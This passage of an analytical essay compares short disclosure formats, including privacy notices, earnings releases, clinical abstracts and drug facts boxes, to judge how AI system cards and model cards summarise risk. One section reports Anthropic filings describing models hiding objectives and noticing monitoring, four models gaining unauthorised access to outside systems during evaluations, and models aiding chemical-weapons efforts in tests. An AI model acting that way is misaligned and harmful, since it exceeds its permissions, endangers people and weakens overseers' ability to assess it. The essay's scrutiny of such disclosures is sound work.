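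The mortgage experiments found large improvements, so that claim goes too far if it means that people can't learn from a better document. The claim is harder to dismiss if it is about decisions. The mortgage researchers showed people the forms and questioned them about the contents, which measured what readers can learn when they have to look. Ben-Shahar and Chilton measured what people do when they have no particular reason to look. A system card has both kinds of reader, such as a safety researcher looking for one test result and a customer skimming a launch post who may have no question in mind.

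Readers' existing beliefs can also affect how they interpret a text. In another experiment that the University of Chicago Law School describes, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 people either vague or explicit extracts from Facebook's and Google's policies on facial recognition and email scanning. The difference in wording had no measurable effect. Many people believed they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when they read the vague text. They seem to have relied on what they already thought such companies were allowed to do.

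### Fixed answers, and whether they are true

Layered notices probably did worse than Privacy Finder because the layered format standardized only the headings. A company could write "personal information" at the top of a section and leave telemarketing out of it. Privacy Finder required a yes or no on telemarketing, just as the mortgage prototype required lenders to fill in a box for the prepayment penalty even if the answer was "none". A lack of attention can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same questions to answer.

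Privacy Finder still let companies add some text of their own, which affected how well readers understood the reports. Walmart and O'Reilly had identical opt-out practices, but 51% of readers answered the opt-out question correctly for Walmart and 79% for O'Reilly, whose report had an extra link at the end. Privacy Finder did no better than the other formats on whether a company might share email addresses with marketers. A later study with 789 participants compared layered and full policies with a standard table, modelled on a food label, and two shorter variants. Its abstract appears in Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Advisory Board Member Lorrie Cranor Submits CUPS Reports to FTC*. *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* (Crompton, 2010) reports that the table came out best.

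Mortgage borrowers also had an easier task. They had two loans side by side and could compare their costs in dollars. Most people reading a privacy policy see only one and have no total to compare. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the benefit of standard formats because they showed each person a single policy. A buyer choosing between two AI models is closer to the borrower, provided that both developers ran the same tests, while a legislator reading about one model is closer to the person reading a privacy policy.

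The timing of the tests also mattered. The CFPB found the fault in its closing-cost section while it could still change the form. Large companies had already been using layered notices for about three years when McDonald and colleagues ran their study.

None of these comprehension tests checked whether a real company's statements were true. The mortgage loans were invented, so the forms were accurate by design, and the privacy researchers marked answers against the text of each policy rather than what the company did with the data. Even so, they found that the full policies of Microsoft, IBM and Walmart had no link to a form for opting out of marketing emails, while the Privacy Finder versions of all three did.

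Privacy labels in app stores have the same weakness, because their categories are fixed but developers fill them in. In telehealth apps, the labels can be incomplete, vague or confusing, and can make users more confident without making them better informed. To find errors that appear in both the label and the app's privacy policy, an auditor has to run the app and record what data it sends and to whom.

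## Earnings releases and risk-factor summaries written by the company

Regulators decided what the fund summaries and mortgage forms had to contain, but a company's own managers write the summary in an earnings announcement, and they gain if it persuades investors to pay more for the shares. AI developers are in much the same position when they write a launch post. Earnings announcements are easier to study than launch posts because share prices react within minutes and researchers can see whether the reaction later reverses.

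### The release and the accounts beneath it

Publicly traded US companies file accounts with the SEC every quarter, and an outside auditor checks the annual set. The accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the official rules for calculating profit. But most people first see the results in an *earnings release*, a press release usually published before or with the full accounts. Managers choose its headline and the order of its contents.

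Many releases give a second profit figure, called *pro forma*, adjusted or non-GAAP earnings, which leaves out items that managers consider unrepresentative, such as the cost of paying staff in shares. The Journal of Accountancy illustrates how much discretion managers have with an invented firm, Champ Co., which has $1 million in operating revenue, $600,000 in operating expenses, a one-off gain of $300,000 and a one-off loss of $800,000. Champ could announce a $400,000 profit from operations, or $700,000 if it adds the gain and ignores the loss, although it lost $100,000 when both are counted.

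*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% adjusted operating margin, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion. A week later, Anthropic amended the documents for its share offering. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended version gave revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Both sets of figures may be accurate, but someone who saw only the adjusted margin would think the quarter had been profitable.

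Adjusted figures can be useful. A loss from a factory fire is a poor guide to next year's profits, so investors may reasonably want to see the result without it. But adjusted figures can mislead investors when managers choose the adjustments, and which figure to put first, to make the results look as good as possible.

### Which figure comes first

Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto (2004), in *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases*, tested whether managers do this. They collected 1,518 releases by hand and scored each profit figure by whether it first appeared in the headline, in the first two paragraphs, further down, or only in the tables at the end. They then calculated the gap between the pro forma and GAAP scores. A company that put pro forma profit in the headline and GAAP profit only in the tables had the largest possible gap.

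Companies tended to emphasise whichever earnings figure looked better. If pro forma or GAAP earnings had improved on a year earlier, managers gave that figure a more prominent place. Companies with a pro forma profit and a GAAP loss made the profit more prominent and the loss less so. There was also some evidence that companies with more media coverage were more likely to emphasise pro forma earnings.

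Some of this may have helped investors. GAAP earnings are a poorer guide to the value of high-technology companies and companies with a history of losses, and these companies gave GAAP earnings less prominence. They emphasised revenue instead, perhaps because managers thought it a better sign of future performance. They did not give pro forma earnings more prominence. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues call the managers "strategic" rather than "opportunistic".

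*Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?* (2018) also reports that good news is concentrated in the first section of earnings releases, but managers' incentives apparently don't explain this. People who write about their own work may start with what went well. If so, honest AI developers will also put good news first in their launch posts.

The order of figures in an earnings release affects what readers conclude. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Elliott in which unsophisticated investors rated a company's past performance significantly higher when the pro forma earnings figure came before the lower GAAP figure. Both versions contained both figures, so an auditor checking for omissions would have found nothing wrong with either.

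Share prices also responded more strongly to a surprise in a profit figure when the release emphasised that figure. Bowen and colleagues treat this result as supplementary, because measuring a surprise requires knowing what investors expected, and analysts usually forecast only one of the two figures. The stronger reaction isn't necessarily a mistake, since investors may just have noticed useful information sooner.

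Later price movements help separate these explanations. Suppose good results justify a rise from $100 to $102. If a striking headline pushes the price to $103 and it then slips back to $102, investors overreacted. Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2018), in *Headline Salience, Managerial Opportunism, and Over- and Underreactions to Earnings*, looked for this pattern in more than 17,000 releases. Some headlines only announced that results were out, and others described the results without numbers. About 28% gave performance figures, according to the American Accounting Association, the paper's publisher.

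The magazine *CFO* reported that headlines with more figures were followed by higher returns over three days and larger reversals over 60 days. Percentages had more effect than dollar amounts. In an earlier draft, *Headline Salience and Over- and Underreactions to Earnings*, Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2013) found that companies with more figures in their headlines had higher current earnings, but that those earnings were less likely to last.

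Headline figures didn't help companies whose earnings barely met analysts' forecasts or fell short of them. Investors probably weren't swayed by these figures because they had an independent number to compare with the company's. Readers of a launch post seldom have a forecast of a model's score on a deception test.

Even the length of a headline affects how investors respond to news. In research at the University of Chicago, Umar used randomised headlines on Seeking Alpha, an investment website, and found that lengthening a headline by one standard deviation cut views by 12%, with larger effects among less sophisticated investors. Umar also studied earnings releases, where companies with long names have longer titles whatever their results. A one-standard-deviation increase in title length reduced trading around the announcement by 5% and made the price reaction 0.4 percentage points too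 small, which took up to a month to correct.

### Why readers don't assume the worst

A reader who is suspicious enough could avoid being misled by selective emphasis. If companies put good numbers in headlines, a headline without numbers is a bad sign. Economists have worked out how far this suspicion could go. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and can either prove it or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, a buyer's best guess would be 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to speak. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 would speak too. That would leave only 1 and 2, so sellers with a 2 would also speak. Buyers would then be right to assume that a silent seller has a 1, and no seller could gain by staying silent.

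In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play this game for money in a laboratory. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. As the theory predicts, senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones, but they withheld more than predicted because many receivers guessed too high when the number was withheld. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical. Readers of launch posts get little such feedback, because someone who assumes that an unmentioned test went well may never learn otherwise.

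Readers of real summaries also have a harder task than the receivers in the experiment, who knew that the sender had a number. A customer often doesn't know which tests an AI developer ran, and can't sensibly assume the worst about every test that a two-page summary leaves out.

Requiring disclosure doesn't solve the problem if the writer can make the information hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same researchers required senders to report their number truthfully but let them present it as a long string of numbers that the receiver had to add up. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes reading them. Some receivers may not have realised that a complex report suggested an unfavourable number, or they may have been too confident about their arithmetic. A developer that puts a bad result on page 212 of a system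 card has disclosed it, but can expect many readers to miss or misjudge it.

### Letting a machine write the summary

If managers write flattering summaries because they gain from them, another person or an algorithm could write the summaries instead. *Automatic Summarization of Earnings Releases* (Cardinaels, Hollander and White, 2019) compared managers' summaries of earnings releases with summaries that algorithms produced from the same text. The algorithms' summaries were generally less positive, often without losing relevant information.

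They then ran experiments with individual investors. People who received a release with an automatic summary valued the company lower and were more confident in their valuation. They also had the release itself, so the summary apparently affected how they interpreted the full text. However, a lower valuation isn't always more accurate, and greater confidence is welcome only if the judgment is good.

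Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, used an OpenAI language model to summarise both managers' discussions of results in annual reports and transcripts of companies' calls with investors. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone explained share price reactions better than the originals' tone did. But they also exaggerated the tone of the source, making positive documents sound more positive and negative ones more negative.

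Machine summaries can therefore be more sober than managers' summaries and still magnify the full document's slant. A machine summarising a system card also cannot restore a test result the developer left out. Kim and colleagues judged the summaries by how well they explained share prices, which does not show whether the summaries kept each bad finding.

### The equal-prominence rule

The United States regulates the emphasis in earnings releases directly. In April 2001, two industry groups issued guidelines that still allowed companies to put either GAAP or pro forma profit in the headline, according to Bowen and colleagues. That December, after a run of accounting scandals, the SEC warned companies that antifraud law also covers pro forma figures. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then required the SEC to write rules that would hold pro forma figures to much the same standard as the shareholder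 statement in *TSC*, according to WilmerHale's *Corporate Advisor*.

Under the resulting rules, which took effect in 2003, a company that uses an adjusted figure in its earnings release must show how that figure differs from the nearest GAAP figure and give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence.

Companies had begun to change before the rules existed. Bowen and colleagues found a highly significant shift in emphasis from pro forma to GAAP earnings between 2001 and 2002. Companies with more media coverage increased their emphasis on GAAP earnings after the SEC began paying closer attention. The warnings may have caused this, or the scandals may have made investors and reporters harder to impress, but we can't tell which from the timing.

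Early evidence on the rules was discouraging. CFO magazine reported that only about a quarter of the companies that had stopped using pro forma figures credited the rules. The software company Intuit had even moved its pro forma earnings higher in its releases. Chuck Hill, a former research director at Thomson Financial First Call, a firm that collected analysts' forecasts, thought companies were taking advantage of lax enforcement.

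Companies could also argue about what "prominence" meant, so in 2016 SEC staff published examples of violations. A company breaks the rule if it puts an adjusted figure in a headline without the GAAP figure, puts the adjusted figure first, or prints it in bolder or larger type. It also can't call an adjusted result "record performance" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently. In 2018, the SEC fined the security company ADT $100,000 for breaking the rule, a trivial sum for a company with more than $4 billion in annual revenue. But the case shows that a regulator can enforce a rule about emphasis even when every number is true.

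The rule only works if there is an official figure to present alongside the company's own. AI developers have no equivalent of GAAP, and they choose many of their own tests, so a regulator would first have to decide which results should get equal prominence.

### A two-page summary of a long risk section

Companies have a different incentive when they write about risks. A company selling shares to the public must describe the main risks in its prospectus. If the shares then fall and investors sue, having warned them helps the company's defence, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. This can produce the avalanche of information that Justice Marshall feared.

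A rule the SEC adopted in 2020 requires any company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages to put a summary of no more than two pages near the front, written as short bulleted or numbered statements. The summary must cover the principal risks, but the company decides which risks those are.

The SEC hoped that the 15-page threshold would also encourage companies to write less. Recent technology offerings show little sign of this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum. The figure for Meta, which went public in 2012, was 15,600. These companies face unusual risks, so they are weak evidence about companies in general. But the rule gives a company no further reason to keep its risk section short once it has passed 15 pages.

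There is little evidence on whether the two-page summaries inform investors. The rule controls their length and position, which are the easiest features to check. In the mortgage experiments, the gains came from a form that also specified which amounts the lender had to fill in.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. A two-page summary of it has to condense about 46 pages into each page. The executive summary of the Fable 5 system card is also two pages long, but each page condenses more than 150.

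### One risk in Anthropic's documents

Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Readers can compare what the company wrote for investors in the prospectus, under securities law, with what it wrote in its safety documents. One risk to compare is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

The front of the prospectus is mostly reassuring about AI safety. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and directs readers to page 26 for the risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company writes in the introduction that AI could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well".

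The wording is much darker in the risk section. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning about using its own models, which write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research. Anthropic says misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result.

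Its safety documents express the same risk as a rating:

| Document (2026) | Anthropic's wording on misalignment |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 system card, June (as corrected) | Risk "very low" |
| Risk report, August | Risk raised from "very low" to "low" |
| Prospectus risk section, October | Models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale"; ability to measure alignment "may decline" |

These statements would probably leave readers with very different impressions, although they don't contradict one another, since an event can be both possible and unlikely. The prospectus warnings describe what might happen without estimating how likely it is, while the ratings give a likelihood in one or two words.

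According to the trading platform Webull, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August partly because of greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating. The prospectus apparently describes the same incidents. Mills reports that four models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during such evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. An investor who read this passage would know much more about what had happened than one who saw only the rating change.

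Anthropic was blunter about weapons in its safety document than in its prospectus. In February, it reported that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests where the models operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In the October prospectus passage that ABC News quotes, Anthropic warned that its most capable models have abilities that could help "malicious actors" develop such weapons. Unlike the February statement, this passage describes possible misuse rather than something the models did. The difference isn't necessarily spin, since newer models may have behaved better.

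The documents are also written for different readers. A risk report from Anthropic opens with the question of how far its systems pose catastrophic risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic has to explain how each danger could hurt the business, so it describes a serious AI accident as a source of reputational damage, public backlash and new regulation. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

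Close readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's prospectus was. Mills called it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz thought it downplayed the danger "quite a lot", partly because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, saying that concerns "have been raised" inside and outside the company. They seem to be judging it by different standards. The filing is candid for a prospectus, since ordinary companies don't warn shareholders about human extinction. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes, and a reader would hardly guess those numbers from the filing's sentence about concerns. Amodei's estimate covers AI in general, so it doesn't contradict a "low" rating for Anthropic's current models.

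Many people will have seen these warnings only in a summary of a news story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), about an earlier draft of the prospectus, has three AI-generated bullet points at the top. They include the existential warning and the warning that models' awareness of monitoring makes their safety harder to assess. The reporter had already selected the bad news, so keeping it in the summary was easier than it would have been when summarising the prospectus itself.

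## Clinical trial abstracts and the drug facts box

System cards look more like scientific papers than fund leaflets, and many of their readers are experts. Medicine can help show whether expertise protects readers from a slanted summary, because researchers have run experiments on doctors. A medical paper opens with an *abstract*, a summary of a few hundred words written by its authors, and many doctors read nothing else.

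### What counts as spin

Researchers who study medical reporting call reporting *spin* when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) write in *Do infographics 'spin' the findings of health and medical research?* that spin can come from a bias the writers haven't noticed as well as from an intent to mislead. Spin overlaps with selective emphasis but is broader, because it also includes wrong conclusions.

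Suppose a trial compares a new migraine drug with an older one. The researchers choose headache days per month as the *primary outcome*, the main result that the trial is designed to measure. Headache days fall by 3.0 with the new drug and 2.8 with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dizziness affects 20% of people on the new drug and 5% on the old one. The abstract could spin these results in several ways:

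| Form of spin | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reporting only the change within one group | "Patients on the new drug had three fewer headache days a month." |
| Switching to a secondary outcome | "The new drug significantly improved sleep." |
| Picking out a subgroup | "Women under 40 had significantly fewer headaches on the new drug." |
| Treating no clear difference as proof of equality | "The new drug works as well as the old one." |
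| Claiming the benefit anyway | "The new drug is better at preventing headaches." |
| Playing down harms | "The new drug was well tolerated." |
| Promotional wording | "These remarkable results offer new hope." |

The first three sentences could all be true. The fourth is unsupported, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes two real abstracts that called a drug "well tolerated" despite a common side effect. In these trials of the antipsychotic Abilify as an extra treatment for depression, 25% of patients on the drug developed akathisia, a severe restlessness, compared with 4% on a placebo.

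Studies that don't assign treatments at random can rarely show what caused a change. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, found some form of spin in 84% of 128 abstracts. The most common form was causal language, which appeared in 53% of them. One example is the claim, from a study of seven patients, that a drug "increases" oxygen in brain tissue.

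### Testing spin on doctors

For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues collected published abstracts that had spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials that had found no significant effect on the primary outcome. They rewrote the abstracts without spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten one. The clinicians were unusually expert readers who had written trial reports, served as trial investigators or reviewed French research grants.

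The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings as 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without. The effect is small and imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), and both groups gave low ratings on average.

Clinicians who read the abstracts with spin also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1) and were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). Some of them probably sensed a problem, but the group still rated the treatment higher. The extra interest could be a benefit of an enthusiastic summary if people go on to read the full article and it is more sober.

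Specialists have since misreported this trial. The ASCO Post wrote that the researchers had rewritten the abstracts to add spin, but the spin was in the originals. A 2026 review, *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, reversed the result on rigour. The trial's own abstract also seems to have lost a minus sign, because its confidence interval for rigour (−1.13 to 0.05) doesn't fit the difference of −0.59. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) repeated that interval in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*.

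Few researchers have tested readers. Only two of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed looked at how spin affects interpretation. Later experiments have had mixed results.

Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, found no effect of overstated conclusions on how beneficial physicians thought a treatment was. They gave each of 567 Japanese primary care physicians one of five abstracts, either with an overstated conclusion or with one that was not overstated. The two versions were otherwise identical, and both included the primary results, which the researchers had added wherever the original left them out. Physicians rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 out of 10 when the conclusion was overstated and 4.18 when it was not. They rated the overstated conclusions as less valid (3.88 against 4.84).

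This was a mild test, though. One of the five "overstated" conclusions reported strong evidence that the treatment did not relieve the main symptoms, and then mentioned possible small improvements in sleep and mood. The volunteers may also have been more interested in reading research than most doctors, since only 11% of those invited opened the study's website.

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) found that heavier spin had a much larger effect in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*. They invented a trial of two drugs for back pain and showed it to 297 people in France and the UK, 81% of them students. The version with spin had a flattering title, favourable subgroups and phrases such as "much better". Readers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that one drug was better. When the difference narrowly missed statistical significance,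 the median answer was 1 without spin and 6 with it. The 57 professionals showed a similar pattern.

Even without spin, readers overreacted to whether the result was statistically significant. In another version, the P value was 0.04 instead of 0.06, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the median answer without spin was 7. The measured advantage was 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale in both versions, so readers went from firm disagreement to firm agreement over a tiny change in the evidence. An AI developer that reports only whether a model crossed a risk threshold could cause the same overreaction without any spin.

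Physiotherapists had trouble spotting spin too. Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, gave them an abstract either with or without spin. Most of those who read the version with spin didn't spot it, and that group had moderately more confidence in the treatment than the group that read the version without spin.

Spin may sway patients more than doctors. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* tested news stories on 900 patients and caregivers. Spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points out of 10, compared with 0.7 points among Boutron's clinicians. The texts were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

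Expertise seems to partly protect readers from misleading summaries, probably more when the summary includes the main result. More than 60% of the physicians in Shinohara's study said they relied mostly on the results section, and only about 15% on the conclusion. But most readers of Jankowski's abstracts with spin accepted the claim even though the abstracts gave the primary result, among better-looking figures. Experts who see only that a model's alignment risk is "low" are worse off than either group, because they have no result to check the word against.

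### Checking abstracts against papers

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* covers 17 studies that checked abstracts against their full papers. The studies reported inconsistencies at rates from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%. The range is so wide partly because some studies counted minor differences and others counted only major ones.

Muller and colleagues studied 119 trials with a non-significant primary outcome and compared three accounts of each. The shortest was an infographic, a one-page visual summary that many health professionals read instead of the article.

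| Where spin appeared | Infographic | Abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results section | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Conclusion | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| Anywhere in these sections | 33% | 26% | 26% |

Spin in the results was significantly more common in infographics than in either of the longer layers. Writers with less room have to leave out more results, and they seem to keep the flattering ones. Spin in the conclusions didn't follow this pattern, and the overall differences between layers could be due to chance.

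Similarly, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* identified spin in the conclusions of 48% of abstracts and 54% of main texts across 93 reports of heart trials. An auditor who compared only the two conclusions would pass many of these abstracts as faithful. To catch the spin, the auditor has to compare the conclusions with the results. An auditor of a system card has to do the same, because the executive summary can accurately repeat an overconfident sentence from the body of the card.

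### A checklist for abstracts

In 2008, CONSORT, a group that sets standards for reporting trials, published a checklist of what an abstract should contain, such as who took part, how the trial assigned treatments and what happened to the primary outcome. The group thought all the items would fit in 250 to 300 words.

Abstracts have become somewhat more complete since then. In psychiatry, they went from reporting 38% of the items to 45%, according to *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*. The checklist probably doesn't explain much of this improvement, because journals that endorsed it scored 45.9% and journals that didn't scored 45.4%. A study by Hopewell and colleagues provides better evidence. It tracked major general medical journals over time and suggested that implementing the checklist improved abstracts, according to *Reporting of critical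 care trial abstracts*.

Many journals never adopted the checklist. None of the four critical care journals in that paper endorsed it, nor did any of the ten nursing journals in *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts*.

An abstract can include every item on a checklist and still contain spin, such as an unjustified conclusion. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 78% of 51 abstracts of trials with a non-significant primary outcome. Shinohara's experiment suggests that the checklist is still worth having, because physicians who could see the primary result weren't measurably swayed by an overstated conclusion.

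### The drug facts box

The *drug facts box* is a one-page table of a drug's benefits and side effects that gives the chance of each outcome with and without the drug. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch developed it at Dartmouth Medical School because US drug advertisements rarely showed how well a drug worked. Only 13% of those in popular magazines gave any data on benefits.

The advertisements that did give data tended to exaggerate. One claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The claim was accurate, since the risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, but the drug prevented a stroke in only about 1 patient in 77.

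In 2009 the Dartmouth team published two national randomised trials of the box, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. All participants saw advertisements for two drugs, with real data but invented names. Some also got the boxes, and the rest got the standard small print on risks and side effects.

The first trial had 231 participants and compared two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. The second, with 219 participants according to The Doctor Will See You Now, was about preventing heart disease. The figures for which heartburn drug people chose are Woloshin's, from WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*

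| Share of participants who | Standard small print | Drug facts box |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the better heartburn drug was "a lot more effective" | 8% | 70% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | about 30% | 68% |
| Knew how much a statin cut heart-attack risk | 9% | 72% |

Without the box, 65% of people in the second trial overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These are among the largest gains in any test of a short disclosure. Unlike the mortgage experiments, the heartburn trial also asked people to choose between two drugs, but the choice was hypothetical and made by mail.

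Most of the improvement probably came from giving people the numbers at all, because the standard small print didn't include figures on benefits. The researchers agreed, writing in a passage quoted by HCPLive that most people chose wrongly without the data and correctly with it. The trials therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from putting the figures in a table rather than a paragraph.

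The layout probably helped as well. If 25% of patients on a drug feel restless, a reader needs to know whether 4% or 24% feel restless without it, and the box puts the two figures side by side. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested versions of the box against standard leaflets, which already list side effects, and people understood the side effects better with the box. So the benefit doesn't come only from adding missing information about how well a drug works.

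The source of the numbers matters too. The box draws on reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff spend up to a year examining a company's evidence. An AI developer could easily copy the table's format, but would usually fill it with results from its own tests.

### Why the box did not spread

An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended requiring the box in printed advertisements and package inserts. In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress then told the agency to consider it. The FDA replied that it needed at least three to five more years to decide. Schwartz and Woloshin complained about the delay in 2013. They had an interest in the outcome as founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

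One difficulty is that someone has to decide which trials and outcomes go in each box. The Dartmouth team wrote a handbook for this and tested it with seven FDA reviewers in 2007. The FDA also had a reasonable worry about the numbers. In its guidance for drug labels, the agency recommends less detail when a result doesn't translate readily into ordinary practice, such as a change on a depression scale that might differ with other patients. Schwartz and Woloshin answer that in those cases the agency should explain what the number means, or admit that the drug may not have an important effect.

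Drug companies also have little reason to volunteer a table like this, since "nearly half" sells a drug better than "1.3 percentage points". They write the first draft of the official label for doctors, which the FDA then reviews and approves. The label is in effect a summary of the FDA's own reviews, which often run to hundreds of pages. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that FDA-approved labels for new cancer drugs retained fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important to the approval.

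Even if every drug had a facts box, the boxes could mislead readers about some newer drugs. Most of the FDA's cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2023 were based on indirect measures such as tumour shrinkage, and fewer than a third had evidence that patients lived longer. Readers could learn the trial's results from a clear table of tumour responses and still be mistaken about what the drug would do for them.

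Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, describe three official formats used in the United States: the label, a Medication Guide for patients, and a short "snapshot" of the trials. The Medication Guide for Abilify still lists side effects without giving the likelihood that the drug will help.

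## Model cards tested on readers

Model cards resemble the drug facts box, but the developer fills them in and no agency checks the numbers. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues set out the format in a 2019 paper so that cards would show how well a model worked for different groups of people. Their template put ethical considerations at the end and described them only vaguely. In *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej suggest that this may be why published cards often lack detail on ethics.

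### What cards contain

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosts hundreds of thousands of model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) covers the site in October 2022, when 32,111 of its 74,970 models had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. But only 17% of the cards had a section on risks and limitations, and even among the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% did.

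The site then grew about tenfold, and risk reporting got no better. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, analysed 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had the same risk text as another card. Only 2,672 cards, about one in 170, had a risk section of their own. Some copying is reasonable, because a developer who makes small changes to someone else's model inherits most of its risks. But readers can't learn from the copied text what the changes did.

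More recent figures come from Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, who checked 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 topics:

| Topic | Share of cards that covered it |
|---|---|
| Model architecture, evaluation metrics, computing requirements | over 90% each |
| Safety evaluation | about 65% |
| Bias and fairness | about 60% |
| Uses the model is not meant for | about 60% |
| Interpretability (how the model reaches its outputs) | about 20% |

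A caption in the paper says safety-critical topics often fall below 50% coverage, but of the four in the table, only interpretability does. Shallow coverage is a bigger problem than missing topics. A card counted as covering a topic even if it had only one superficial sentence on it, and many cards mentioned safety, bias and limitations without giving details.

These percentages look far better than Rao's 14%, but they probably don't show that cards have improved. A sample of 100 is a poor guide to a site with hundreds of thousands of cards, many of them presumably for experiments that nobody else uses. Large AI companies also document their models much more fully than most developers on the site.

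Mamirov and colleagues also found information on how to use a model under 97 different section names. Many model cards don't even have standard headings, as layered privacy notices do, so a buyer comparing two cards may not know where to look.

Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten model cards closely. All ten explained the model's data, training process or results, while six assessed the risks of using the model. Those six included four of the five cards that earlier researchers had praised, but only two of the five for models that were trending on Hugging Face.

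The gaps may exist partly because model cards take effort to make. In interviews with specialists for *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), a language-technology researcher thought that cards were uninformative because they are difficult to make. Developers also have less reason to spend that effort on a model's faults than on its test scores.

### A card that reported a bad result

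In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Companies and investigators use such tools to find images that nobody has identified before. The card has separate headings for demographic performance and known limitations.

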